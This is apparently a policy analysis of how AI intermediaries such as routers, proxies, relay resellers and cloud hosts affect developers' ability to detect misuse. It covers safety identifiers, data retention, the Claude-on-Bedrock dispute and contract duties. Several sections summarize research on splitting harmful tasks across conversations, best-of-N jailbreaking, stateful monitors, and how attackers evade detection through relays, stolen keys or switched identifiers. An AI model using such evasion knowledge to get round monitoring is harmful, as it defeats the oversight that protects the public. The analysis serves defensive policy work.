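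The threat of suspension does give intermediaries a reason to cooperate. OpenRouter warns app makers that if they send no codes, a block caused by one user can affect their whole account. An intermediary that has kept records can respond by finding the abuser itself, but one that keeps no records and passes on no codes may be unable to, even if it wants its access back. DuckDuckGo would be in that position with Duck.ai.

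Blocking individual users has problems too. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, even if the block was a mistake. The app maker's simplest remedy is to give the user a new identifier, but a careless or dishonest app maker could do the same for a real abuser, and OpenAI might not be able to tell the difference.

OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, describes a record called a safety case that OpenAI gives app makers. It contains an identifier, a warning or deactivation notice and sometimes a reason. The app maker can use the record to start its own investigation, but how useful it is depends on what other information the app maker kept.

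### When neither company keeps records

How much visibility the developer loses depends on whether it keeps logs and on what the intermediary does. Some customers get zero data retention (ZDR), so the developer may have no ordinary record of their requests either. In the table, an intermediary "monitors" if it stores requests, screens them and can trace them to users.

| | Developer keeps logs | Developer does not keep logs |
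|---|---|---|
| Intermediary monitors | Either company can investigate, and the intermediary can name the account responsible | The intermediary can investigate; the developer can only check requests as they arrive |
| Intermediary does not monitor | The developer can reread requests, but needs identifiers to sort them by user | The developer can check requests as they arrive, but neither company can go back over them |

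Misuse is hardest to see when neither the developer nor the intermediary keeps records. A developer with logs can compare traffic across many customers and has better classifiers than most small app makers. An intermediary that monitors its users knows who they are and can ban one the same day. If the intermediary is competent and honest, its records are probably more useful than the developer's for stopping a particular person, but the developer cannot count on it being either.

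When a cloud company runs the model, its logs replace the developer's in the table. The developer can then see little in any of the four cases unless the cloud company chooses to share information.

An identifier helps even when nobody stores the text of requests. For customers with ZDR, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests related to hacking, and it can also limit a safety identifier once that user's suspicious activity crosses a threshold. It presumably keeps some tally of flags after discarding the requests. In the invented example, OpenAI could count 40 flags against one code and cut that user off, although it could not read the other 160 requests afterward. If the app sent no codes, the same 40 flags would count toward the threshold for the whole organization.

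Counting flags doesn't help detect someone who splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, because none of the parts is flagged. To recognize the task, a company would have to compare the requests with each other. If neither the developer nor the intermediary has kept the requests, this is impossible even with an accurate user identifier.

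## How much misuse goes undetected because intermediaries do not look?

Nobody, including developers, cloud companies and intermediaries, appears to have published a figure for how much misuse goes undetected because an intermediary kept no records, ran no classifier or passed on no identifiers. Academic audits of routing services examine how the services treat their customers. For example, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked ten commercial services for swapped models, wrong bills and uneven delays. The results help customers find out whether a service is cheating them, but don't show what the customers are doing.

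Estimating how much misuse goes undetected because intermediaries don't monitor would require knowing how much misuse passes through them and how much more of it someone would catch if they did monitor. Laboratory tests give rough values for the second quantity, but the only evidence on the first comes from developers' threat reports, investigations of the gray market and a few cases that outsiders found. Together, this evidence suggests that the lack of monitoring lets little additional misuse go undetected when a single conversation is enough to reveal it, and considerably more when the misuse is spread across many conversations. No one knows how often misuse is spread out in this way.

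### Laboratory tests

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is the most direct test of how much a user identifier helps detect misuse. It used 336 scenarios drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and generated attacks, in which someone pursued a harmful goal through several separate conversations. A detector that judged each conversation alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. A second detector, which kept a running list for each user ID of the harmful components the model had supplied, caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's alarms were correct, so the second did not catch more attacks by flagging users indiscriminately.

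Splitting up a task also made the models more likely to comply. In 1,080 runs on nine models, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task arrived in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new conversation. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

The 30-point gap between the detectors probably overestimates what intermediaries withhold. Isak and Dressman assumed that an attacker keeps one user ID throughout, but a careful attacker would switch IDs. They also tested only two kinds of attack, and experts had listed the components of each in advance.

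A developer that receives no identifiers can still compare the text of requests. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* groups similar requests from different accounts and sends the most suspicious groups to a language model for review. The table compares this monitor with one that sees one conversation at a time, and also includes the *Magnet* result.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Caught one conversation at a time | Caught by comparing conversations |
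|---|---|---|---|
| *Magnet*, grouped by user ID | Balanced test set | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| *Stateful Online Monitoring*, grouped by similar text | 10 times the attack traffic | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% |
| *Stateful Online Monitoring*, grouped by similar text | 100 times the attack traffic | 55% | 65.8% |

The rows are not comparable because the attacks and the scoring differ. In the second and third rows, a monitor gets credit for a whole campaign if it blocks any one harmful request. The last two rows matter for routers and anonymizing proxies because the method needs no help from the intermediary, but it does require the developer to keep something from earlier requests, which zero data retention (ZDR) may rule out.

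The advantage shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and a large developer handles far more than 100 ordinary conversations for every attack. In the last row, both monitors also wrongly refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations, or 14,700 per million. A developer that tolerated fewer wrongful refusals would catch fewer attacks.

Sun and colleagues got worse results when they tested ten defenses on 91 harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, along with 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each defense to block at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No defense stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task that were new to the defenses, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

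In their mathematical analysis, innocent users' identifiers matter as well as attackers'. If ordinary users return under recognizable identities, a stranger's request for a sensitive component stands out, and the service can block it with little effect on anyone else. The service has to treat ordinary users and attackers alike if they all look like strangers every time. Duck.ai makes everyone look like a stranger, so a developer can't tell them apart this way, even if hardly any of Duck.ai's users are attackers. Recognizable users help only against an attacker who gets one try. An attacker who can keep retrying and learn from what the service blocks eventually gets through even an ideal defense of this kind.

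However, an ordinary classifier can catch some misuse on its own. The standard monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* identified essentially all attacks that took place within one conversation, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per session. An intermediary that forwards requests to the developer's API does not weaken that kind of check.

How much misuse goes undetected because an intermediary withholds identifiers depends on how much of it is spread over several conversations. In *Magnet*, withholding identifiers lowers detection of such cases from 75% to 44.6%. If the same drop applies to misuse passing through an intermediary, and detection of other cases doesn't change, roughly three more cases in every hundred go undetected when one in ten is spread out, and roughly 15 more when half are. No published evidence shows which share is closer to the truth.

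### Cases in developers' threat reports

Developers found several of the best-known cases of misuse in their threat reports by linking requests or accounts. In 2025 attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations, and hid the operation by dividing it into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that were used to seek help with phishing and that OpenAI banned together. It also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban.

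The largest case involving intermediaries is one of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do this with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers.

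That averages only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. A lawful router or anonymizing proxy with no harmful intent would have withheld most of these clues from Anthropic.

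Still, Anthropic caught the campaigns even though the proxy services were trying to hide them. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The prompts were repetitive and extremely numerous, a pattern that a developer can see no matter who forwards them. A person who wanted help with one crime would not produce that pattern. The distillation case is therefore good evidence that intermediaries can carry misuse on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they can conceal it for long.

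Other cases involved stolen or resold access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it later named Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group stole Azure OpenAI keys from paying customers, got around the service's safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Google's threat report of February 2026 described Xanthorox, a service that was marketed to criminals as a custom-built private model but ran on commercial products, including Gemini. In its August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that offered romance scammers help from several companies' models and had more than 10,000 users a month.

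The operators of these services knew what they were selling, so better monitoring rules for honest intermediaries would not have changed their behavior. Monitoring by the customers whose keys the thieves used might have helped, because a business knows what its staff normally do and might notice a thief before the developer did. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions recent misuse through business customers' stolen credentials and gives this as one reason for keeping data for 30 days.

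These reports can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, sorted into seven areas of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also groups its cases by type, such as scams and covert influence operations. Readers can't tell from either grouping how many offenders held their own account and how many came through someone else's.

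A larger sample also covers only detected attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware, but undetected attackers may have behaved quite differently.

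### Why detected cases mislead

Threat reports suffer from selection bias because a developer can describe only the misuse it found. If intermediaries make misuse harder to find, the reports will understate how much of it passes through intermediaries.

Suppose 100 offenders use a developer's service directly and another 100 use it through intermediaries. The developer catches 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its report would show 80 cases, a quarter of them through intermediaries, although the true share is half. If it caught nobody in the second group, the report would show no misuse through intermediaries. A lack of cases involving Duck.ai or OpenRouter is therefore only weak evidence that their users behave well.

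Developers' reports can also overstate the typical scale of misuse, because developers choose which cases to publish and have reason to prefer large, dramatic ones. A reader who sees only these reports could easily conclude that misuse usually involves thousands of fake accounts, when most of it may be one person asking for something forbidden. Anthropic also has an interest in how readers interpret its account of distillation, which it presents as support for US restrictions on chip exports. Its evidence may be sound, but outsiders cannot check the underlying logs.

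Tips from outside reduce the bias somewhat. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, alongside its own detection tools and enforcement team. An intelligence partner might notice a scam website and trace it back to the model that wrote it, even if the request had passed through a router. But such tips are more likely when misuse leaves public evidence. They will not reveal a person who asks for help stalking a former partner and never posts anything.

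It is hard to interpret which models were misused in Anthropic's September report for the same reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that, apart from one distillation case, none involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Perhaps the stronger safeguards on those models worked, or criminals preferred cheaper models. Anthropic may also not yet have found the misuse, since the models had been on general sale for only part of the period.

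Offenders also divide their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. A routing service is unusually well placed to notice this, because one customer's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pass through it. If the service does not monitor those requests, possibly nobody can see the whole operation.

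### The relay market

Unauthorized resale of access is the best-documented way around developers' controls. Chinese users call the relays that sell this access "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some people register or buy accounts, others provide phone numbers and identity checks, and a relay operator pools the accounts and sells access, often at about a tenth of the official price. When Anthropic bans an account, a replacement can be running within hours.

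Matt Lenhard's July 2026 investigation, *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, found a package with a nominal $3,333 of Anthropic credit on sale for 425 RMB, or about $60. The ten busiest relays he tracked drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month. The market has price-comparison sites, affiliate programs and a daily lottery for API keys. Visits are a poor measure of use because some customers may visit a relay's website many times, while others may connect through software without ever opening it.

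Okta, which sells login and identity systems, investigated smaller services advertised mainly on underground forums and messaging apps. One of them, Poison Claude, had left a status page open to the internet that showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service also had fewer than 1,000 users. Poison Claude told customers that it pooled accounts holding free promotional credit, including credit for Amazon Bedrock. AWS would have been responsible for noticing misuse in any requests that ran on Bedrock.

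Okta also counted more than 105,000 suspected automated attempts to sign up with an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from 251 IP addresses between June 2023 and July 2026, an average of fewer than 100 a day. These were attempts, not successful registrations, and the video company was the target of the fraud. The count shows that people try to create fake accounts in bulk, but it does not measure misuse through intermediaries.

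Most relay customers seem to want cheap or otherwise unavailable access rather than help with a crime. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them. The shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied appeared in academic papers, whose authors had no obvious reason to hide from a safety classifier. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, some buyers may not realize that the discounted access breaks the developer's terms.

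How much misuse the relays hide therefore depends partly on what counts as misuse. If using Claude from an unsupported country counts, nearly all the Claude traffic that relays carry for customers in China is misuse, and the developer evidently misses a lot of it. If only harmful uses such as malware and scams count, the market's size is very little help in estimating how much misuse there is. A relay with 881 customers might have 800 who want a cheap coding assistant, and either one or fifty who are writing ransomware.

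Some requests also never reach the developer of the advertised model. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by testing which obscure facts they know, found that 7 of 28 shadow endpoints did not match the models advertised. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. If a cheaper model answered a request sold as Claude, any misuse in that request should not be counted as Claude misuse that Anthropic missed, although another developer's model may still have helped with the harm.

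Qian argues plausibly that bans lose much of their effect when people use a relay, because the developer bans an account that the offender never owned. Qian also argues that the relay operator, and not the US developer, controls how the model runs for the relay's users. That goes too far, since whoever runs Claude can still refuse a request that a relay forwards.

This evidence does not show how many offenders use Duck.ai, OpenRouter or Venice. Those companies are identifiable and publish their terms, so a developer that objects to their conduct can write to them or end their contracts. A relay hides from the developer, but it may still look at its users' traffic. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some relays make their real profit by selling their logs to other companies as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is.

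The two groups are connected in one way. Lenhard lists customer-support chatbots without strict limits on what they will answer among the sources of cheap access, because resellers can use them to reach the underlying model for free. A shop that never looks at its chatbot's traffic could be serving a relay's customers without knowing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the investigation made him even more cautious about putting his own AI applications online. Lenhard expects more of this as developers introduce identity checks, since people who can no longer open their own accounts will look for an app with looser checks.

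### Cases that outsiders found

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys that use AI models to talk to children. One was Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its products off sale.

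FoloToy put the toy back on sale before the end of the month, after what it called a week of safety review. Press reports noted that the toy's settings now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, but did not establish whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access or the company was reaching the models in some other way.

FoloToy was a direct customer, so OpenAI had the text of any conversation that GPT-4o answered, and probably the instructions to speak as a toy. There is no public sign that OpenAI acted before the testers did. Either its classifiers missed the conversations, or they flagged them and nobody followed up, or the offending exchanges were too few to stand out. An adult may legitimately ask a model where people keep matches, so a classifier would have to account for the listener's age to detect the problem.

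It is also unclear how closely FoloToy was monitoring its product. No evidence shows that it deliberately avoided looking, and the fault lay in the product, not in a user who set out to abuse it. The case does show that an intermediary's failure can persist until an outsider buys the product and tries it. The manufacturer would probably have found the same fault in a few hours of testing, without storing any child's conversations.

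PIRG tested more toys in December, including a rabbit made by Alilo, which said the toy used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain. Alilo might have bought access through another company, or its claim might have been wrong. Either way, OpenAI had to investigate whether a toy on public sale used its model.

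Outsiders can test a toy or count a careless relay's users, but they can't sample the private requests that people send through a proxy. The cases they find will therefore come mostly from products that anyone can buy, and from harm that testers find shocking. These cases are proof that developers miss some misuse, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

### Open-weight models

Better monitoring by intermediaries would detect more harm than it stopped if offenders could move to open-weight models. A person who runs such a model on their own computer sends no requests to anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports arguments that capable open-weight models make controls at a few large computing companies partly obsolete, and that restricting access to the models moves the risk elsewhere.

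Some offenders still use hosted models instead of running open-weight ones themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that malicious operators, like everyone else, use hosted models because they are easy to access and the most capable. An experiment in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* gives some idea of the difference in capability. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, working alone, solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises. When it directed several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a small part of the job, together they solved between 36.7% and 40%.

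Newer open-weight models would do better alone, so the need for a hosted model may shrink. But the experiment also shows that monitoring can still be useful when attackers have a free alternative, because an attacker can plan in private with an open-weight model and still need a stronger one for the hard parts. Those requests pass through a company that could monitor them, though they are the least likely to seem suspicious individually.

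Many people rent access to open-weight models from a host such as Venice instead of running the models themselves. The developer then has no classifier that could refuse a blatant request the host lets through. If the host does not screen requests, nobody examines its users' misuse, even when a single message would have revealed it, and the only remaining check is whatever the model learned to refuse in training.

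## What monitoring do developers and clouds require, and what do they waive?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS all look for misuse by default, but they waive parts of that work for some customers, mostly storage and human review and seldom automated screening. Anthropic's standard contract holds an intermediary responsible for its users' conduct but contains no general duty to identify those users or to store or screen their requests.

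### What each company keeps

The table compares the standard rules for business customers. Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. These include Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and answers are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, though some customers now have exemptions.

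| Service | Kept by default | Who may read it | Who can get an exemption | What the exemption does not cover | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All requests, up to 30 days | OpenAI staff | Customers that OpenAI approves | Suspected CSAM; flagged content under Safety Retention | Everything, since OpenAI runs the model |
| Anthropic API | All requests, up to 30 days; flagged content, up to two years | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Customers with ZDR agreements; fewer for Covered Models | Flagged content | Everything, since Anthropic runs the model |
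| Google | 55 days on the Gemini API; flagged content, up to 90 days on Vertex | Google staff | Depends on the contract | Flagged content on Vertex, for requests through OpenRouter | Some Claude customers must allow sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Flagged content that needs human review | Authorized Microsoft employees | Customers that meet its eligibility criteria | Automated review | No prompts or answers |
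| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for most Claude models; flagged requests for OpenAI's commercial models, up to 30 days; all Fable requests, up to 30 days | AWS staff | Eligible customers, model by model | Apparent CSAM in images | No prompts or answers, but possibly usage information |

A buyer can get less monitoring by buying the same model from a different company. Anthropic keeps requests sent to Claude Opus 4.8 through its own API for up to 30 days unless the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. AWS keeps no requests sent to the model through Bedrock, whatever retention setting the customer chooses, and the customer does not have to apply or give a reason.

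The difference between developer and cloud is smaller for OpenAI's models. OpenAI logs every request by default, while AWS keeps only those that a classifier flags. AWS would therefore have few saved requests to compare if an attacker split a task into parts that each looked harmless.

AWS also lets a customer forbid retention across its whole organization. Bedrock then rejects requests to any model whose developer requires retention, so the customer loses access to Fable but can still use the other models.

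### Modified Abuse Monitoring and Safety Retention

OpenAI offers two main exemptions from its abuse-monitoring logs, and a customer needs approval for either. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring both keep prompts and answers out of the logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring lets the customer keep using features that save text. The Responses API, for example, stores answers for at least 30 days by default. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, a chatbot's answers may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers, but not in the logs OpenAI uses to enforce its policies.

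OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption under ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of those models, and its staff may read it. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention. OpenRouter uses the same name more broadly, for a label that can cover requests no classifier flagged.

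OpenAI tells the customer in writing before Safety Retention begins, which is fair to an honest app maker but would also warn a dishonest one. OpenAI keeps only flagged content, so Safety Retention is most useful when an app's users keep sending requests that trigger the classifiers and OpenAI needs to read them to find out why.

Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring, like those with ZDR, become responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. OpenAI's data-controls documentation does not specify how they should meet these responsibilities. A bank could monitor its employees' computers, but DuckDuckGo has chosen not to identify the people who use Duck.ai, and it has accepted the same responsibility for them if its ZDR terms include this condition.

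Some customers have to give up ordinary monitoring because of where they want to store their data. Before storing data in a region outside the United States, OpenAI customers must get approval for one of the company's abuse-monitoring controls and sign an amendment on retention. In Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and several other places, the options are ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. European customers can also qualify through Safety Retention or a form of storage without routine human review.

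A Japanese app maker that only wants its data to stay in Japan must therefore leave OpenAI's ordinary logging system, and it pays 10% more for newer models. OpenAI may have made this rule because it might otherwise store or read the logs outside the chosen region. The rule leaves OpenAI with weaker records of requests from some customers who never objected to monitoring and may have no better way to police their users.

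### Monitoring without human review

Customers with highly sensitive data, and others who don't want Microsoft to store and read their prompts, can apply for monitoring without human review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" for these customers but gives no figures, and it is unclear whether it expects to miss more abuse, accuse more innocent customers, or both. Because employees normally see only the flags that automated review cannot settle, removing human review probably mainly affects ambiguous cases, such as a novelist's questions about poison.

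Microsoft still emails exempt customers when it detects possible abuse, and tells them to be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption. A company can look up what happened if it has kept its own records, but an intermediary that keeps nothing may be unable to show that a flag was a mistake, because neither it nor Microsoft has the conversation.

### The dispute over Claude on Bedrock

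Before June 2026, one of Bedrock's main attractions was that model developers never saw customers' prompts and answers. AWS told customers that Bedrock did not store this text or share it with developers, and that no human had access to it. But the June 1 version of AWS's Service Terms already allowed Bedrock to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations, according to ConductAtlas, which compared successive versions of the terms.

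Anthropic received some information about Bedrock customers. Its terms for Bedrock, dated September 17, 2024, described notifications about how much a customer used Claude and whether anyone had submitted harmful content (Anthropic, 2024). The equivalent terms for Google's cloud, issued that March, gave only the volume of use as an example (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic could therefore learn that a Bedrock customer had a problem, but could not read the conversation that caused it.

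On June 9, 2026, AWS released Fable 5 on Bedrock with a short-lived requirement that customers share their text with Anthropic for 30 days. Customers agreed by turning on `provider_data_share`, the only setting AWS then accepted for Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". It also changed its Service Terms that day to require their consent. Older Claude models kept their existing rules.

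Critics responded within days. Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis argued that companies had paid for Bedrock because it was a neutral intermediary between them and the developers. "The broker is now a passthrough," he wrote. He also objected that AWS had given security teams no warning. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, and when AWS announced the model, it had not yet published instructions for blocking the setting.

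InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the requirement a deal breaker, and a commenter with health data who had the necessary HIPAA contract with AWS but not with Anthropic. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements, whether they bought from Anthropic or from a cloud provider. It also warned that a software supplier could switch to one of these models overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. People using the supplier's app might then have their text retained without having agreed to anything new.

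Farris was right that Bedrock could no longer promise to keep all customers' text away from developers. But most of Bedrock's models still worked as before, and customers could decline to use Fable 5, so Bedrock had not become a renamed version of Anthropic's own service. Farris concluded only that AWS had made Bedrock's neutrality conditional.

AWS and Anthropic also told customers different things about where the data would be. AWS said the data would leave AWS, while Anthropic said that data retained through Bedrock would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it in place. But a hospital worried about patient confidentiality would care at least as much about who could read the data as about who stored it.

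On June 12, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, later announced Fable 5's return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She described stronger guardrails against misuse but did not say who would receive customers' data.

AWS made a smaller change on June 15. Some Anthropic products, such as the coding agent Claude Code, add metadata to the requests they send to Bedrock. ConductAtlas recorded a new term that lets AWS tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present. Anthropic can then learn which product people are using, but not what they wrote.

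On September 1, AWS removed a 12-week-old clause from its Service Terms that required text to be shared with Anthropic. ConductAtlas found the change by comparing the new terms with the August 20 version. In its September launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS described a replacement setting, `aws_review`, which keeps both the text and the human review inside AWS.

AWS and Anthropic also let some customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR through December 31, 2026. These customers had to be eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that AWS (2026) said it had built with Anthropic to let customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control. AWS limited this exemption to "internal use". A bank could therefore give its employees Fable without retention, but the wording seems to exclude an app that serves the public. This distinction is sensible because the bank knows who its employees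 are and can discipline them.

By late November, AWS's general documentation applied the `aws_review` rule to Fable 5.2 as well. AWS now treats the old sharing setting as a legacy option, and turning it on sends nothing to the developer. The European edition of AWS's abuse-detection rules limits human review to requests that a classifier has flagged, while the general documentation allows AWS to review any request to these models. The European edition also ends the temporary ZDR on December 31, while the general documentation offers ZDR to eligible customers without giving an end date.

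Anthropic's contract still gives it broader rights than it uses on Bedrock. Its *Service Specific Terms* allow it to retain and review requests to Covered Models, and to process the data of customers who use those models through a cloud. AWS currently sends Anthropic no text to review, but AWS says only that it does not support sharing "today". A customer who wants assurance that sharing will not resume would have to negotiate for it.

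### Anthropic's reason for keeping data

Anthropic says it requires 30 days' retention because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each failed attempt may look unimportant, but someone who has the whole series can see what the attacker is doing. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, and argues that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires comparing requests across accounts as well as over time.

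The laboratory tests in *Magnet* and *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* support the general point. But the argument is a reason for someone to keep the text, and that need not be Anthropic. AWS, for example, can look for repeated jailbreak attempts on Bedrock without sending them to anyone else.

Keeping the data in AWS has two disadvantages. If an attacker uses both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, each company holds only some of the attacker's requests. AWS's reviewers may also know less about Claude's weaknesses than the people who trained it. These disadvantages matter most for a determined attacker who uses several services, and much less for someone who sends 300 versions of one prompt through a single Bedrock account.

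The choice of 30 days is harder to evaluate. A longer period would catch slower attacks but expose more private text, and Anthropic gives no figures comparing these effects. It also leaves ZDR available for its less capable models, even though attackers can try best-of-N jailbreaking on those too. The company seems to think that the greater harm a Covered Model could do justifies keeping more data about its users.

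### When a company may resell Claude

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to use Claude to power products for its own users but prohibit reselling Anthropic's services without express approval. The terms do not define resale. A code editor with Claude built in is clearly a product, but a routing service that sells plain access to Claude looks more like a reseller and would presumably need approval, which the Chinese relays do not have.

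Anthropic's September 2024 terms for Bedrock customers barred them from building competing products but did not mention resale. The version of August 18, 2025, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, bans resale. Anthropic is formally the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so it has a contract with these customers even though it cannot read their requests. It would probably need AWS, an outside tip or a public advertisement to discover that one of them was reselling Claude.

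Some companies resell Claude with Anthropic's approval. Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government agencies, passes Anthropic's terms on to its buyers, who agree that they and their users will follow Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anthropic's user profiles also let a platform mark a customer as a reseller, so Anthropic evidently expects some chains of resale to be legitimate.

An app maker must also ensure that its users follow the Usage Policy, but the Commercial Terms do not require it to have each user sign the policy. The terms do require the app maker to tell users that Claude's factual statements may be wrong, which it could do with one line at the bottom of the screen.

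The Usage Policy has further requirements for certain products. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, the version that took effect on November 12, 2026 requires a qualified person to review Claude's recommendations in areas like medical diagnosis, credit and hiring, and requires companies to disclose that they used AI. It also has guidelines for public chatbots and children's products. The policy applies to cloud customers and to people who use Claude through another company's product. A lender that follows these rules will review Claude's advice before rejecting a loan, but it may never check whether an employee is using Claude to write phishing emails.

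### Whether intermediaries must look

Anthropic's Commercial Terms impose no general duty on an intermediary to store its users' requests or run a classifier over them. An intermediary must help Anthropic verify the intermediary's identity, but the terms do not require it to verify its users' identities. It must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised its account, but has no similar duty to report a legitimate user who asks Claude for help with a crime.

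The 2024 Bedrock terms came closer to requiring oversight, because they obliged customers to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users followed the policy. A company could perhaps have met that standard by writing good terms of service, but one that ignored repeated signs of abuse would have had trouble defending itself. The 2025 version dropped this wording and provided only that customers and their users may use Claude in compliance with the policy. The newer rule is stricter about the result, since a customer's efforts no longer excuse a user's violation. However, until something goes wrong, it gives Anthropic less basis for objecting that a company isn't monitoring its users.

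Customers must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about their use of Claude. But the terms do not require them to record which user sent each prompt, so if Anthropic asks who sent a suspicious one, a company that kept no records can truthfully reply that it does not know. Anthropic could then demand better records as a condition of continued access, but the misuse would already have happened.

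OpenAI's safety identifiers are also optional, so both developers leave much of the decision about monitoring to the intermediary. That may be reasonable for a hospital with its own security team, but it is much less reasonable for a company that advertises anonymity to strangers.

### What happens after a violation

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It promises only reasonable efforts to give notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Either side may end the contract over a serious breach, but it must give 30 days' notice, and the other side can avoid termination by fixing the breach in that time.

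AWS and Microsoft usually respond to a problem first by emailing the customer. Microsoft normally gives the customer a chance to explain or correct it, except in severe or repeated cases. An intermediary without records might have to promise improvements and hope that the user responsible does not come back.

If someone sues Anthropic because an intermediary's user broke the Usage Policy, the intermediary must also defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. Anthropic's terms limit most other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but this obligation has no limit. An app maker that had paid Anthropic $50,000 over that period could in principle owe $5 million.

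That possibility should encourage intermediaries to monitor their users, but a small company might go bankrupt before it paid $5 million. The victim would also have to trace the harm to Claude and to a particular app. If the app maker had kept no records, the victim might never do so, and not monitoring could therefore reduce the app maker's chance of paying.

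## Can misuse be detected without people reading the traffic?

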